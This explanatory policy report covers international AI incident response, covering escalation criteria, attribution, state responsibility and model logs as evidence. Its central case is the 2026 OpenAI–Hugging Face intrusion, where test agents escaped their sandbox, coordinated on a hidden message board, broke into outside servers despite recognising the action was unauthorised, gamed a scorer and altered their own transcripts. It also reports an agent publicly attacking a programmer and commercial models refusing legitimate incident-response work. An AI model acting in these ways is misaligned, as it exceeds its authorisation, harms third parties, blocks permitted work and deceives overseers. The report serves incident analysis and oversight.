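| Sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok, 2026 | Escalate | Pattern of incidents that spread across borders |
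| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, 2026 | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm from chatbots, 2025 onwards | Escalate | Pattern of incidents that spread across borders |
| Public attack on a programmer by an OpenClaw agent, 2026 | Alert | Hazard that could recur in other systems |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, 2025 | Discard | No confirmed link to AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems, 2024 | Discard | Military exclusion |
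| School shooting in Canada by a ChatGPT user, 2026 | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence, 2024 to 2026 | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| Russian disinformation planted for AI training, from 2024 | Escalate | Severe combined harm |

The criteria worked best for distinct, serious events in which AI had a clear role, and less well for harm that accumulates. In the Grok case, users were generating about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, and regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. The paper gives two accounts of why this case met the criteria. In one, the combined harm reaches the severity threshold, while in the other it stays at level 3 and only the spread across borders leads to escalation. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the severity criterion is "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm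 because its upper levels describe tangible losses.

The time limits in criterion 4 also caused trouble because investigators linked the Russian incidents to one another months or years after they happened. Even the 90-day limit would have expired by then, and the procedure has no step for reopening a case.

The test is useful for finding gaps in the criteria but weak evidence that they would work in a crisis. The same team wrote the criteria, picked the incidents and scored them, and left exercises with outside officials for later. The team also did not run a large set of harmless events through the flowchart, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would produce.

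The test also came before the Hugging Face intrusion and included no case in which an agent broke into a network without anyone intending it. The closest case involved the OpenClaw agent, which researched a programmer who had rejected its code and published an attack on him. The team scored this case on the basis that the developer could still intervene, but it is hard to see how they could know that, since nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

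### China's severity levels and response phases

Chinese emergency law grades natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies as particularly serious, serious, relatively serious or ordinary, and the grade helps decide which level of government takes charge. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has started to extend this approach to AI. Its September 2025 guidelines for generative AI services sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

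The paper mainly covers the top of such a scale. It defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with the highest tier of China's disaster relief plan. The hospital intrusion would fall far short of that unless it spread.

For the response itself, the paper uses the four phases of Chinese emergency management rather than the four levels:

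- *Prevention and preparedness*: developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, decide in advance what they will do if a model crosses one, and open channels to the authorities.
- *Monitoring and early warning*: developers test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, while computing providers look for signs that a model is copying itself.
- *Response and rescue*: companies restrict access to the model, fix what they can, and report to regulators or the public.
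- *Recovery and reconstruction*: investigators look for failures without assigning blame, and companies revise their plans.

Most of the detail concerns the first two phases, where the thresholds apply to a model's capabilities rather than to what has gone wrong. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI uses such thresholds, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. These would help officials apply criterion 3, because they would already have test results for a stolen model. The thresholds would help less in the hospital case, since a fairly ordinary agent can cause an outage if someone connects it to the wrong network. The response phase includes reporting to regulators and the public, but no step for warning another government.

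Chinese authorities do act at home before a catastrophe. After the OpenClaw agent spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails and production data.

### The hospital at hour 2 and hour 24

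At 04:40 in country B, two hours after the records system fails, the technicians suspect an AI agent because the commands came faster than a person could type, but they have no proof. Suppose that by hour 24 the company in country A has found the run, shut it down and given the run's records to its government, which has passed a summary to country B. The hospital has restored its system from a backup and knows of no deaths, and no other hospital has reported an intrusion.

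| Criterion | Hour 2 | Hour 24 | Does the answer need company records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | Suspected, low confidence | Yes, high confidence | Yes |
| 2. Scope | In scope if no field is excluded | In scope, a civilian test | Only if military systems are excluded |
| 3. Immediate trigger | Unknown | No, the company has stopped the run | Yes |
| 4. Pattern | Unknown | None found so far | Yes, for a shared model or set-up |
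| 5. Severity of harm | Level 3 or 4, a matter of judgement | Probably level 3 | No |
| 6. Spread across borders | Unknown | No sign of it | Yes, for the agent's other targets |
| 7. Permanent harm with effects abroad | Too early to tell | Probably none | In part |
| 8. Near miss | Too early to tell | Yes, so send an alert | Yes, to identify the failure |

At hour 2, country B can score only the severity of the harm with confidence. If officials rate the outage at level 4, they escalate. If they rate it at level 3, they need answers that only the company has. A cautious official could also escalate under criterion 3, because nobody has confirmed that the intruder can be stopped. But by the same reasoning, officials would send every break-in by unidentified software to the channel.

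The company would have the opposite problem. If an engineer had noticed the run at 02:20, the records would have shown within minutes that the intruder was an AI agent and whether it had tried other networks, but not whether any ambulances had been turned away. Missing developer data was the most consistent gap in the ten test cases. In the espionage case, Anthropic, which had built the model, detected and investigated the campaign and published the findings. Outside researchers could not verify its main claims.

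It is odd that the result at hour 24 is only an alert, when an agent from one country has used machines in a second to disable a hospital in a third. This happens because the confirmed harm occurred in one country. A single death among the diverted patients would probably raise the rating enough for escalation, even though the agent's actions would be the same.

An alert at hour 2 would be easier to defend. Gomez and colleagues accept that a country has grounds to send one if it lacks information held abroad or cannot make a foreign developer act. Both are true of country B at 04:40. Its officials could send what they know and mark their confidence as low.

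### Early triggers and false alarms

The main objection to thresholds based on confirmed harm is that they are met too late. Gomez and colleagues make this objection to most of the triggers in current law and illustrate it with the Canadian school shooting. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The example shows the harm that waiting can allow, but it was chosen with hindsight. Judging whether a lower threshold would have been better would require knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

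One objection to early triggers is that they rely on guesses. Someone has to judge whether a chatbot's help was "expert-level", or how much a stolen model would add to what a criminal could already do. The accused in the ricin case, for example, was a doctor who already knew basic toxicology. Gomez and colleagues themselves warn that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless alarm and reduce confidence in the process.

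Whether an early trigger for warning other governments is worth having depends heavily on its false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that officials see 1,000 suspicious AI events in a year, of which 10 will become serious incidents. The trigger catches 9 of the 10 but also fires on 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Other governments then receive 59 warnings, of which about 15% are real. The trigger does more good than harm only if the benefit of a real warning is more than 50/9, or about 5.6, times the harm of a false alarm. It is easy to accept that a warning is worth that much when a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but less obvious when the incident is an intrusion into one hospital.

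There is also an economic argument for notifying early. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when an action may do permanent damage and its effects are uncertain, keeping other options open until more is known has value. Gomez and colleagues apply this to incidents by starting with a high severity rating and lowering it later. Doing so within one government does little harm, but a notice to a rival is harder to take back because the rival has already learned that a laboratory lost control of a system. Together, these points favour early triggers for the few events in criterion 3 and a low-confidence alert for most others, since a mistaken alert does less damage than a mistaken call for a joint response.

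### Military systems

The paper is inconsistent about military AI. As written, criterion 2 excludes no field, to keep severe incidents visible. In the test, however, the team discarded the Israeli case because it was military, and their summary, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, also describes the filter as removing military use. According to the reports behind the case, the Israeli military used AI to mark 37,000 people as targets, with about 20 seconds of human review for each. The military disputes this. Without the exclusion, Gomez and colleagues would have rated the case at level 5, the highest in the test.

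There are practical reasons to exclude military systems, since a civilian office cannot inspect or shut down another country's weapons and governments already have defence channels. But an exclusion would leave out a malfunctioning armed drone or an AI system that interferes with nuclear command, where a misunderstanding could be most dangerous. It would also be impossible to apply at hour 2 of the hospital incident, when country B does not know who ran the agent. And a government could avoid sending a notice by calling the system military.

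Military and civilian systems also affect each other. In the Russian case, a military intelligence server would have been out of scope on its own, but its output ended up in commercial AI systems. Gomez and colleagues suggest a "refer out" route, in which civilian officials would pass a serious military incident to the defence authorities and keep a record for later comparison. The Defense Telephone Link between Washington and Beijing would be too slow for an urgent warning of this kind.

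## Forensic investigation and the problem of attribution

At hour 2 of the hospital incident, country B could judge little beyond the damage, because answering most other questions required records it did not hold. Investigators answer those questions by collecting records from several organisations and piecing them together. This can take a long time even when the companies cooperate, as it did after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. OpenAI recognised its own agents nine days after they first broke into Hugging Face's servers, and outside researchers published their findings five weeks later.

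### Three findings that share a name

People use the word "attribution" for three findings, each of which needs its own evidence:

- *the system*: which AI model carried out the actions, and in which run
- *the operator*: which person or organisation put the model to work
- *the responsible state*: whether international law treats the conduct as a government's own.

In the hospital case, the speed of the commands suggests that an AI agent issued them, and the cloud provider's customer records point to the company in country A. Neither fact shows whether country A's government was involved.

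Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), a widely cited account of how investigators trace hackers, describes attribution as work on three levels that can only reduce uncertainty, not as a technical puzzle with a yes-or-no answer. On the tactical level, analysts ask how the intruder got in and what it did. On the operational level, they work out what kind of campaign it was and what sort of attacker could have run it. On the strategic level, officials ask who was behind it and why. Rid and Buchanan also see attribution as political, writing that "attribution is what states make of it", and they think it takes time, a range of skills and careful communication.

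Their account assumes a human attacker. Analysts often get from the operational level to the strategic one by studying human habits, such as working hours, language and preferred tools. These clues are weaker when an AI agent does the work, because it can run at any hour, and a criminal and an intelligence officer who use the same model may leave very similar code.

### How the intrusion unfolded

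In July OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could reach an internal store of software packages.

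According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, in May agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package store. By 26 May some had reached the internet through the store, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents knocked the store offline. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. The responders replaced it, and testing resumed on 7 July.

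The next day, agents in the new tests found another way onto the internet and set up another message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

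On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them. Early on 11 July agents got one of Hugging Face's data-processing servers to reveal internal credentials, and at 16:07 UTC they ran their first command on one of these servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. By OpenAI's count they ran code on 41 of the servers, gained administrator-level access to a larger cluster and copied four private code repositories. At about 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

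Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and an intruder that moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company had worked out that an autonomous agent framework ran the campaign. It had found no tampering with public models or datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data.

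OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research network, where agents were now breaking into OpenAI's systems. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and told Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

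### From traces to a timeline

Investigators copy evidence before they interpret it, starting with what will disappear first, such as a server's memory and its open connections. They also record who holds each copy. Repair teams want to reinstall the server, which removes the intruder but also destroys the traces. OpenAI's responders preserved the files in the outside account before removing them, and those files led them to Hugging Face. They were less thorough, or at least less forthcoming, about the earlier problem. OpenAI reports that it kept the storage of the package store it took offline on 5 July, but METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

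Investigators must next put events in order, which is hard when clocks disagree. Suppose the company in country A records a log-in at 02:09:20, a file listing at 02:09:23 and a database query at 02:09:31. The hospital's servers show the same three actions at 02:10:00, 02:10:03 and 02:10:11. The gap is 40 seconds each time, so these are probably the same events on two clocks. If the gap varied widely, investigators would suspect a coincidence or a faulty record. METR had a more basic problem, because its transcripts gave times only for the start and end of each run. It estimated the times in between and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

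Once both sides have a timeline, investigators can match the victim's traces to the operator's records. Hugging Face, as the victim, got unusually far with its side. Its analysts recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the company timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). They found the agents' logs on a hacked sandbox the agents had used as a staging post, and compared them with Hugging Face's platform logs. The sandbox belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, so in the hospital case the equivalent records would be on the rented machines in country C.

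noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day. The number of recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July, which fits METR's finding, from OpenAI's records, that many agents stopped early on the 12th.

The two replaced credentials were better evidence than any server address. Hugging Face had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation, but an outsider could have routed an attack through OpenAI's machines. Each company had found its half of the credential match before either knew what the other had. Such a match would be difficult to stage afterwards, and country B should look for one like it.

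### The model, its instructions and its motive

A victim can seldom identify the exact model or its instructions, so investigators depend on the operator for both. METR concluded that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The written instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail. But the agents also received hundreds of assignments from one another on the message board and may have treated those as instructions too. An investigator who read only what OpenAI's staff had written would miss these assignments.

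Investigators then test each rival explanation by checking for the evidence they would expect if it were true. If staff had ordered the attack, the instructions should mention Hugging Face or at least permit outside targets. METR found no instructions that did either. The two reports of 26 August give different accounts of what the agents were trying to achieve.

OpenAI says the agents broke into another company because they wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) gave the same account on 29 July. METR thinks most of them wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a universal cheat that could calculate the flag for any task, so stolen answers would have added little. However, they had read the research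 paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would inspect each run and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version had no such check.

METR also had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. It listed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other runs for about 30%. METR did not have time to check this sorting carefully. The two accounts overlap a good deal, but METR's seems better because it explains why agents that already had the answer kept going.

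Both reports agree that it started with some ExploitGym tasks being impossible, because the specified weakness does not let anyone reach the flag. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

In the last step, investigators report how sure they are of each finding and say when a finding changes. The public record of this case changed several times. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI later added four accounts on outside services and said that Astra, its next flagship model, was not involved. He argues that corrections do no harm if they are dated and explained. The August report added that a model from the same family as Astra, with different later training, had taken part in the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Some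 details still don't match. For example, OpenAI counts 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while METR mentions two.

### Intent when nobody ordered the attack

Country B wants to know whether the harm was intended, but "intended" can refer here to at least three things: what the developer wanted, what risks its staff knew about, and what goal the agent was pursuing.

On the evidence so far, OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was an accident in the sense that matters most to a cabinet deciding whether to retaliate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and METR's reading of the instructions supports this.

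An incident that nobody intended can still result from carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Its responders linked agents to suspicious activity on 27 June and found a serious compromise on 5 July, but testing resumed two days later. OpenAI says that its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. The company's training may also have encouraged the agents' behaviour. When OpenAI later reviewed old training runs, it found that models had sometimes been rewarded for cheating or for probing systems outside their task, and that both behaviours became more common as training went on. Nobody at OpenAI chose that outcome, but a foreign government could fairly ask whether the company should have foreseen it.

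In their reasoning, many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds, and they joined anyway. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. A few held back in some way. One refused to take part, another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data.

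Investigators do not have to settle the philosophical question of whether any of this counts as intent in the human sense. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to look into the "motives" behind serious agent misbehaviour, and puts the word in quotation marks. Knowing an agent's goal is useful to investigators mainly for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent seeking information about a scorer has no reason to destroy a database, and may stop looking when it finds nothing, as one of the coordinating agents seems to have done. If country B's technicians knew the goal of the agent in the hospital, they could better judge whether other hospitals were in danger.

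### When a state is responsible

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of the text as customary law. Under them, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its military and intelligence services, and of others who exercise governmental authority. It is also responsible for the conduct of private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private conduct that it later adopts as its own.

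A state is not responsible for a company's conduct just because the company is based there. It can be responsible for conduct it controls, but the bar for control is high. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but that this did not make it responsible for everything they did. A government that only tests a company's models before release has far less control over the company than the United States had over the contras. None of the reports on the Hugging Face intrusion describes a government role, so on this evidence the intrusion would not count as an act of the United States.

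The answer would probably be different if a military unit had run the test. A state is responsible for what its organs do, even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. The commission wrote that rule with people in mind, and nobody has settled how it applies to software. Still, a government whose officers launched an agent would have a weak case if it argued that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

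The articles do not generally require that a state intended harm. Whether intent matters depends on the obligation at stake. A state's knowledge, however, can be decisive. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to cyber operations. If it does apply, a call at 03:00 also has a legal effect, because country A can no longer say afterwards that it did not know.

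The articles let an injured state take countermeasures, meaning otherwise unlawful steps such as suspending a treaty obligation, but only against the responsible state. The commission warns in its commentary that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If country B retaliated against country A for a private company's failed test, country B could itself be breaking international law.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

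The METR inquiry gave outsiders far more access than a foreign government could normally expect, but OpenAI largely controlled the terms. Two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They read transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis.

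OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, their reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. The inquiry did not cover:

- the extent of the damage
- the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation
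- how the behaviour arose in training
- the break-in to OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR writes that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The marked cuts include details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model. METR gave OpenAI more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning and could publish 30 of them word for word. OpenAI has encrypted the research model and closed it to researchers, so outsiders can't run it again to see whether it would repeat the attack. The security company CrowdStrike also worked on the case for OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that can keep an expert's findings confidential.

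The inquiry nearly missed most of the evidence. After the second visit, the team had about 285 transcripts. It searched them for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the team had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. In a new test, the team traced 99 of 100 messages to agents in the enlarged set. The team learned only on this third visit that some agents had altered parts of their own records.

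Even in the final data, most of the transcripts seemed to be missing a small amount of activity, and some broke off early. METR took OpenAI's word that nobody had redacted them, though it saw no sign of redaction. It could not rule out that other models had played a small part, or that agents had edited records without leaving a trace. It also relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and expects that some of their errors remain. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

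METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but METR stands by its conclusions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the law to force companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents.

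The criticism is fair, but the inquiry was worth having. Its findings about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July are fairly strong, because the team could test whether its data were complete and because it disagreed in print with the company that had invited it. Outsiders still rely mostly on the companies' own accounts for the causes in training and the full extent of the damage.

### Models that refused to help

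Hugging Face's analysts had to sort through thousands of actions, many of them encrypted, and turned to AI for help. They first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work because their safety filters treated requests to decode an attacker's commands as requests to mount an attack. Hugging Face said the models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026) on 20 July. Fortune later identified the models as Anthropic's.

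The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and deciphered most of the material. METR ran into the same kind of filter when it started work at OpenAI, but OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. Hugging Face had no such help, and a hospital would be in the same position. National cybersecurity agencies could solve this by arranging access to unfiltered models in advance, or by keeping a capable open-weight model on their own machines.

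In a crisis between the United States and China, either government might object to findings that depend on an AI model developed in the other country. An open-weight model makes that objection easier to answer, because both governments can run it on the same logs or check the result with a different model.

### What a foreign government could have concluded

Suppose a foreign ministry kept sensitive data on Hugging Face's servers and had to rely on public information. Its position would have changed as follows.

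| Date | New information | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 July | Nothing public | None |
| 16 to 18 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion by an autonomous agent framework | An AI agent did it; the operator could be a criminal, a state or a careless company |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own network, but announces nothing | No change |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face match the credentials in private | No change |
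| 21 to 26 July | OpenAI says that its agents were involved and that it was running a test | OpenAI was very probably the operator; only its word shows that it was an accident |
| 27 July to 4 August | Hugging Face publishes its reconstruction | The victim's evidence supports the account of what happened |
| 5 to 25 August | OpenAI describes earlier warning signs at a security conference | An accident looks more likely, and so does carelessness |
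| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | Outsiders have checked the instructions and the likely motive; no inquiry has examined whether a state was involved |

OpenAI's admission on 21 July was much more credible than a government's denial would have been, because OpenAI took the blame for breaking into another company. It was weaker evidence that no state was involved, because a government that had used a company as cover would want the company to call the break-in an accident. By 26 August a government cover-up had become hard to believe, because someone would have had to forge more than a thousand long transcripts that were consistent with each other and with records Hugging Face had collected separately. A hostile government could still say that OpenAI had chosen what the outsiders saw.

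The five days from 16 to 21 July were the most dangerous, because the ministry would have known that an AI agent had attacked but could only have guessed who was behind it. Wording could easily have led it to guess wrong. *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent*, a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team (ThaiCERT) that was online by 22 July, refers to "attackers", which suggests people using an agent as a tool.

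OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact from 17 July but took three days to realise that they were investigating the same event. General questions about the incident had not revealed the link, but a list of stolen credentials did so within a day. Country B should therefore ask the provider in country C and any suspected company to compare specific details, such as account names, credentials and times, before asking anyone to explain what happened.

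## Model logs as evidence

Model logs are the stored records of what an AI system received, wrote and did during a run. The account names, credentials and times that country B should ask about come mostly from these logs. Logs could also make a denial believable. In the earlier calculation, records that withstood inspection lowered the chance of an attack from 30% to about 6%. That calculation assumed that a convincing fake is hard to make, which is a safer assumption for some records than for others.

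### What a run leaves behind

No single organisation holds the whole record of an AI agent's run. According to *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for gathering evidence about such agents, investigators should expect to find it split between the model's provider, the software framework that runs the agent, the providers of its tools and the deployer. The victim and the infrastructure provider hold other parts. The table matches the main kinds of record to the four questions country B must answer.

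| Record | Who usually keeps it | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, including messages from other agents | Deployer; the company that hosts the model sees the same text | Was it intended? |
| Outputs | Deployer and model host | What happened? |
| Chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts | Model host, which may not show it to the deployer | Was it intended? (weak evidence) |
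| Tool calls and their results | Deployer; the tool's provider has its own version | What happened? Has it stopped? |
| Network traffic | Infrastructure provider and victim | Whose system was it? Has it stopped? |
| Model version | Developer or model host | Whose system was it? |
| Settings, such as permissions and time limits | Deployer | What happened? Was it intended? |
| Access records, such as log-ins and approvals | Each organisation, for its own systems | Whose system was it? Was it intended? |

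Tool calls are usually the most useful log entries for working out what happened. *KYA* (2026) describes a logging system for agents that stores the exact text of each call, including any database command the agent tried to run. This detail matters because, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, a tool can malfunction, or an agent can choose the wrong tool, give it the wrong arguments or use several tools in the wrong order. Any of these faults could have stopped the hospital's records system, and each would need a different repair.

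An agent's own account of its work is much weaker evidence than a tool log. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) explains that a tool log can establish what an agent submitted and what came back, but the agent's explanation establishes only what it said. The paper also warns against filling gaps with good guesses. If an agent cites "in-3" as the source of an account number, investigators need a record that ties that label to a particular document, because even a correct guess is not evidence.

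The same tool call often appears in two logs, the deployer's and the tool provider's. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), the deployer's log may be better for seeing how a tool influenced the agent, and the tool provider's log for seeing the tool's effects. In the hospital case, the company's log would contain the command, while the hospital's server log would show whether it worked.

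Investigators also need the exact version of the instructions and settings. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). An investigator who knew only the name of the model would have missed the cause. However, settings can show only what an agent was able to do, not what it did.

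Access records can help investigators check claims about human approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" for one email, but the server that issues permissions has no permission on file for it, so the firm's claim is false. If the company in country A says that its staff authorised only a closed test, investigators should look for the authorisation in a system that the agent could not write to.

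Access records are much less useful when many agents share credentials. At OpenAI, many research runs used the same credentials for the internal package store, so the name on a log-in could not by itself identify the agent. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI stopped giving the shared credentials to new runs.

### Completeness, clocks, storage and custody

Auditors check separately whether the events in a set of records happened and whether the records include every event. The second is usually harder to establish and matters more for a claim of innocence. Suppose country A says that the agent connected to no other hospital. Under Zhao's rules, a single authenticated entry showing another hospital's address would disprove the claim, but supporting it would take evidence that the log captured every connection the agent made.

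That evidence has to come from someone else's records. The cloud provider in country C could count the connections that left the rented machines. If it counted 212 and the company's log lists 209, three are missing from the log. If the numbers and addresses match, country B can be fairly confident in the log's record of that route out of the machines, but not of any route that neither the provider nor the company monitored.

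Accurate clocks help investigators separate causes from coincidences. The hospital's records system stopped at 02:40. If the company's log shows the agent issuing a command at 02:38, but its clock could be wrong by five minutes, the command may have come before or after the failure. Operators can avoid this by setting all machines' clocks from a common source and timestamping every action. Without such timestamps, investigators have to estimate the times, as METR did after the July intrusion.

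Logs should also go straight to storage that the agent cannot write to. A copy on the agent's own machine is only as safe as that machine, and an agent that breaks into other systems may reach copies there too. OpenAI collected its copy of the agents' message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the board in any way that mattered, partly because they had little reason to, but it could not rule out such changes.

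After someone copies a log, investigators need a chain of custody, the documented history of who held the evidence and whether anyone could have changed it. For each transfer, the holder records the time, the recipient and a digital fingerprint of the file. If the fingerprint in country B matches the one the company recorded in country A, the file did not change on the way. But the match doesn't show whether anyone changed the file before the company took the first fingerprint.

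### A hash chain with three entries

The fingerprint is called a hash. It is a short number that a computer calculates from a text, and changing the text almost always changes the number. In a hash chain, the number for each entry also depends on the number before it, so changing one entry almost always changes the numbers for all later entries. Researchers applied the method to audit logs in the late 1990s.

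A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the log of the hospital run has three entries: *login*, *delete* and *exit*. Give each letter its place in the alphabet and add up the letters in each word, which gives 57, 51 and 58. The first link in the chain is 57. For each later link, multiply the previous link by 7, add the sum for the new word and keep the last three digits:

- second link: 57 × 7 + 51 = 450
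- third link: 450 × 7 + 58 = 3,208, which leaves 208.

The next day, someone at the company changes *delete* to *read*, whose letters add up to 28.

| Entry | Sum of letters | Original link | Link after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| login | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| delete, changed to read | 51, changed to 28 | 450 | 427 |
| exit | 58 | 208 | 47 |

If the forger leaves the old links in place, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 427 where the log has 450. A more careful forger recalculates the whole chain so that the log looks consistent, but it then ends in 47 instead of 208. An outsider who wrote down 208 on the night can show that somebody changed the log. If no outsider has that number, the forgery goes undetected.

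The chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. If faulty software had recorded *read* while the agent was deleting files, the links would have been 57, 427 and 47 from the start, and every check would pass. The chain also cannot show that the log is complete. If the software had never recorded the deletion, the log would contain only *login* and *exit*, with links of 57 and 457, and would also pass.

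In the toy version, any word whose letters add up to 51 could replace *delete*. Real systems use much stronger functions, such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. But a stronger function doesn't help with false or missing entries, so Zhao tests completeness separately, against a record that the agent does not write.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept inside the operator's own systems may reveal tampering, but outsiders must still trust the operator. The paper proposes storing hashes on a blockchain, though it says a trusted timestamping service could do a similar job. The timestamping service looks easier for governments. A company could send the latest hash in its log to an organization abroad every minute, at little cost and without revealing anything about its model.

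### Agents that altered their own records

AI agents can alter logs, a risk that investigators until recently associated only with people. In the July intrusion, some of the agents tried to alter the records of their own runs. METR found clear evidence that they had succeeded in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed. The altered parts of those transcripts did not match what the agents had run.

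All the alterations METR found were small tests and easy to spot. They were aimed at fooling the automated scorer, and METR saw no case of an agent trying to deceive human investigators. Interest in tampering was much more common than success. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in it, and looser definitions put the figure at around 50%.

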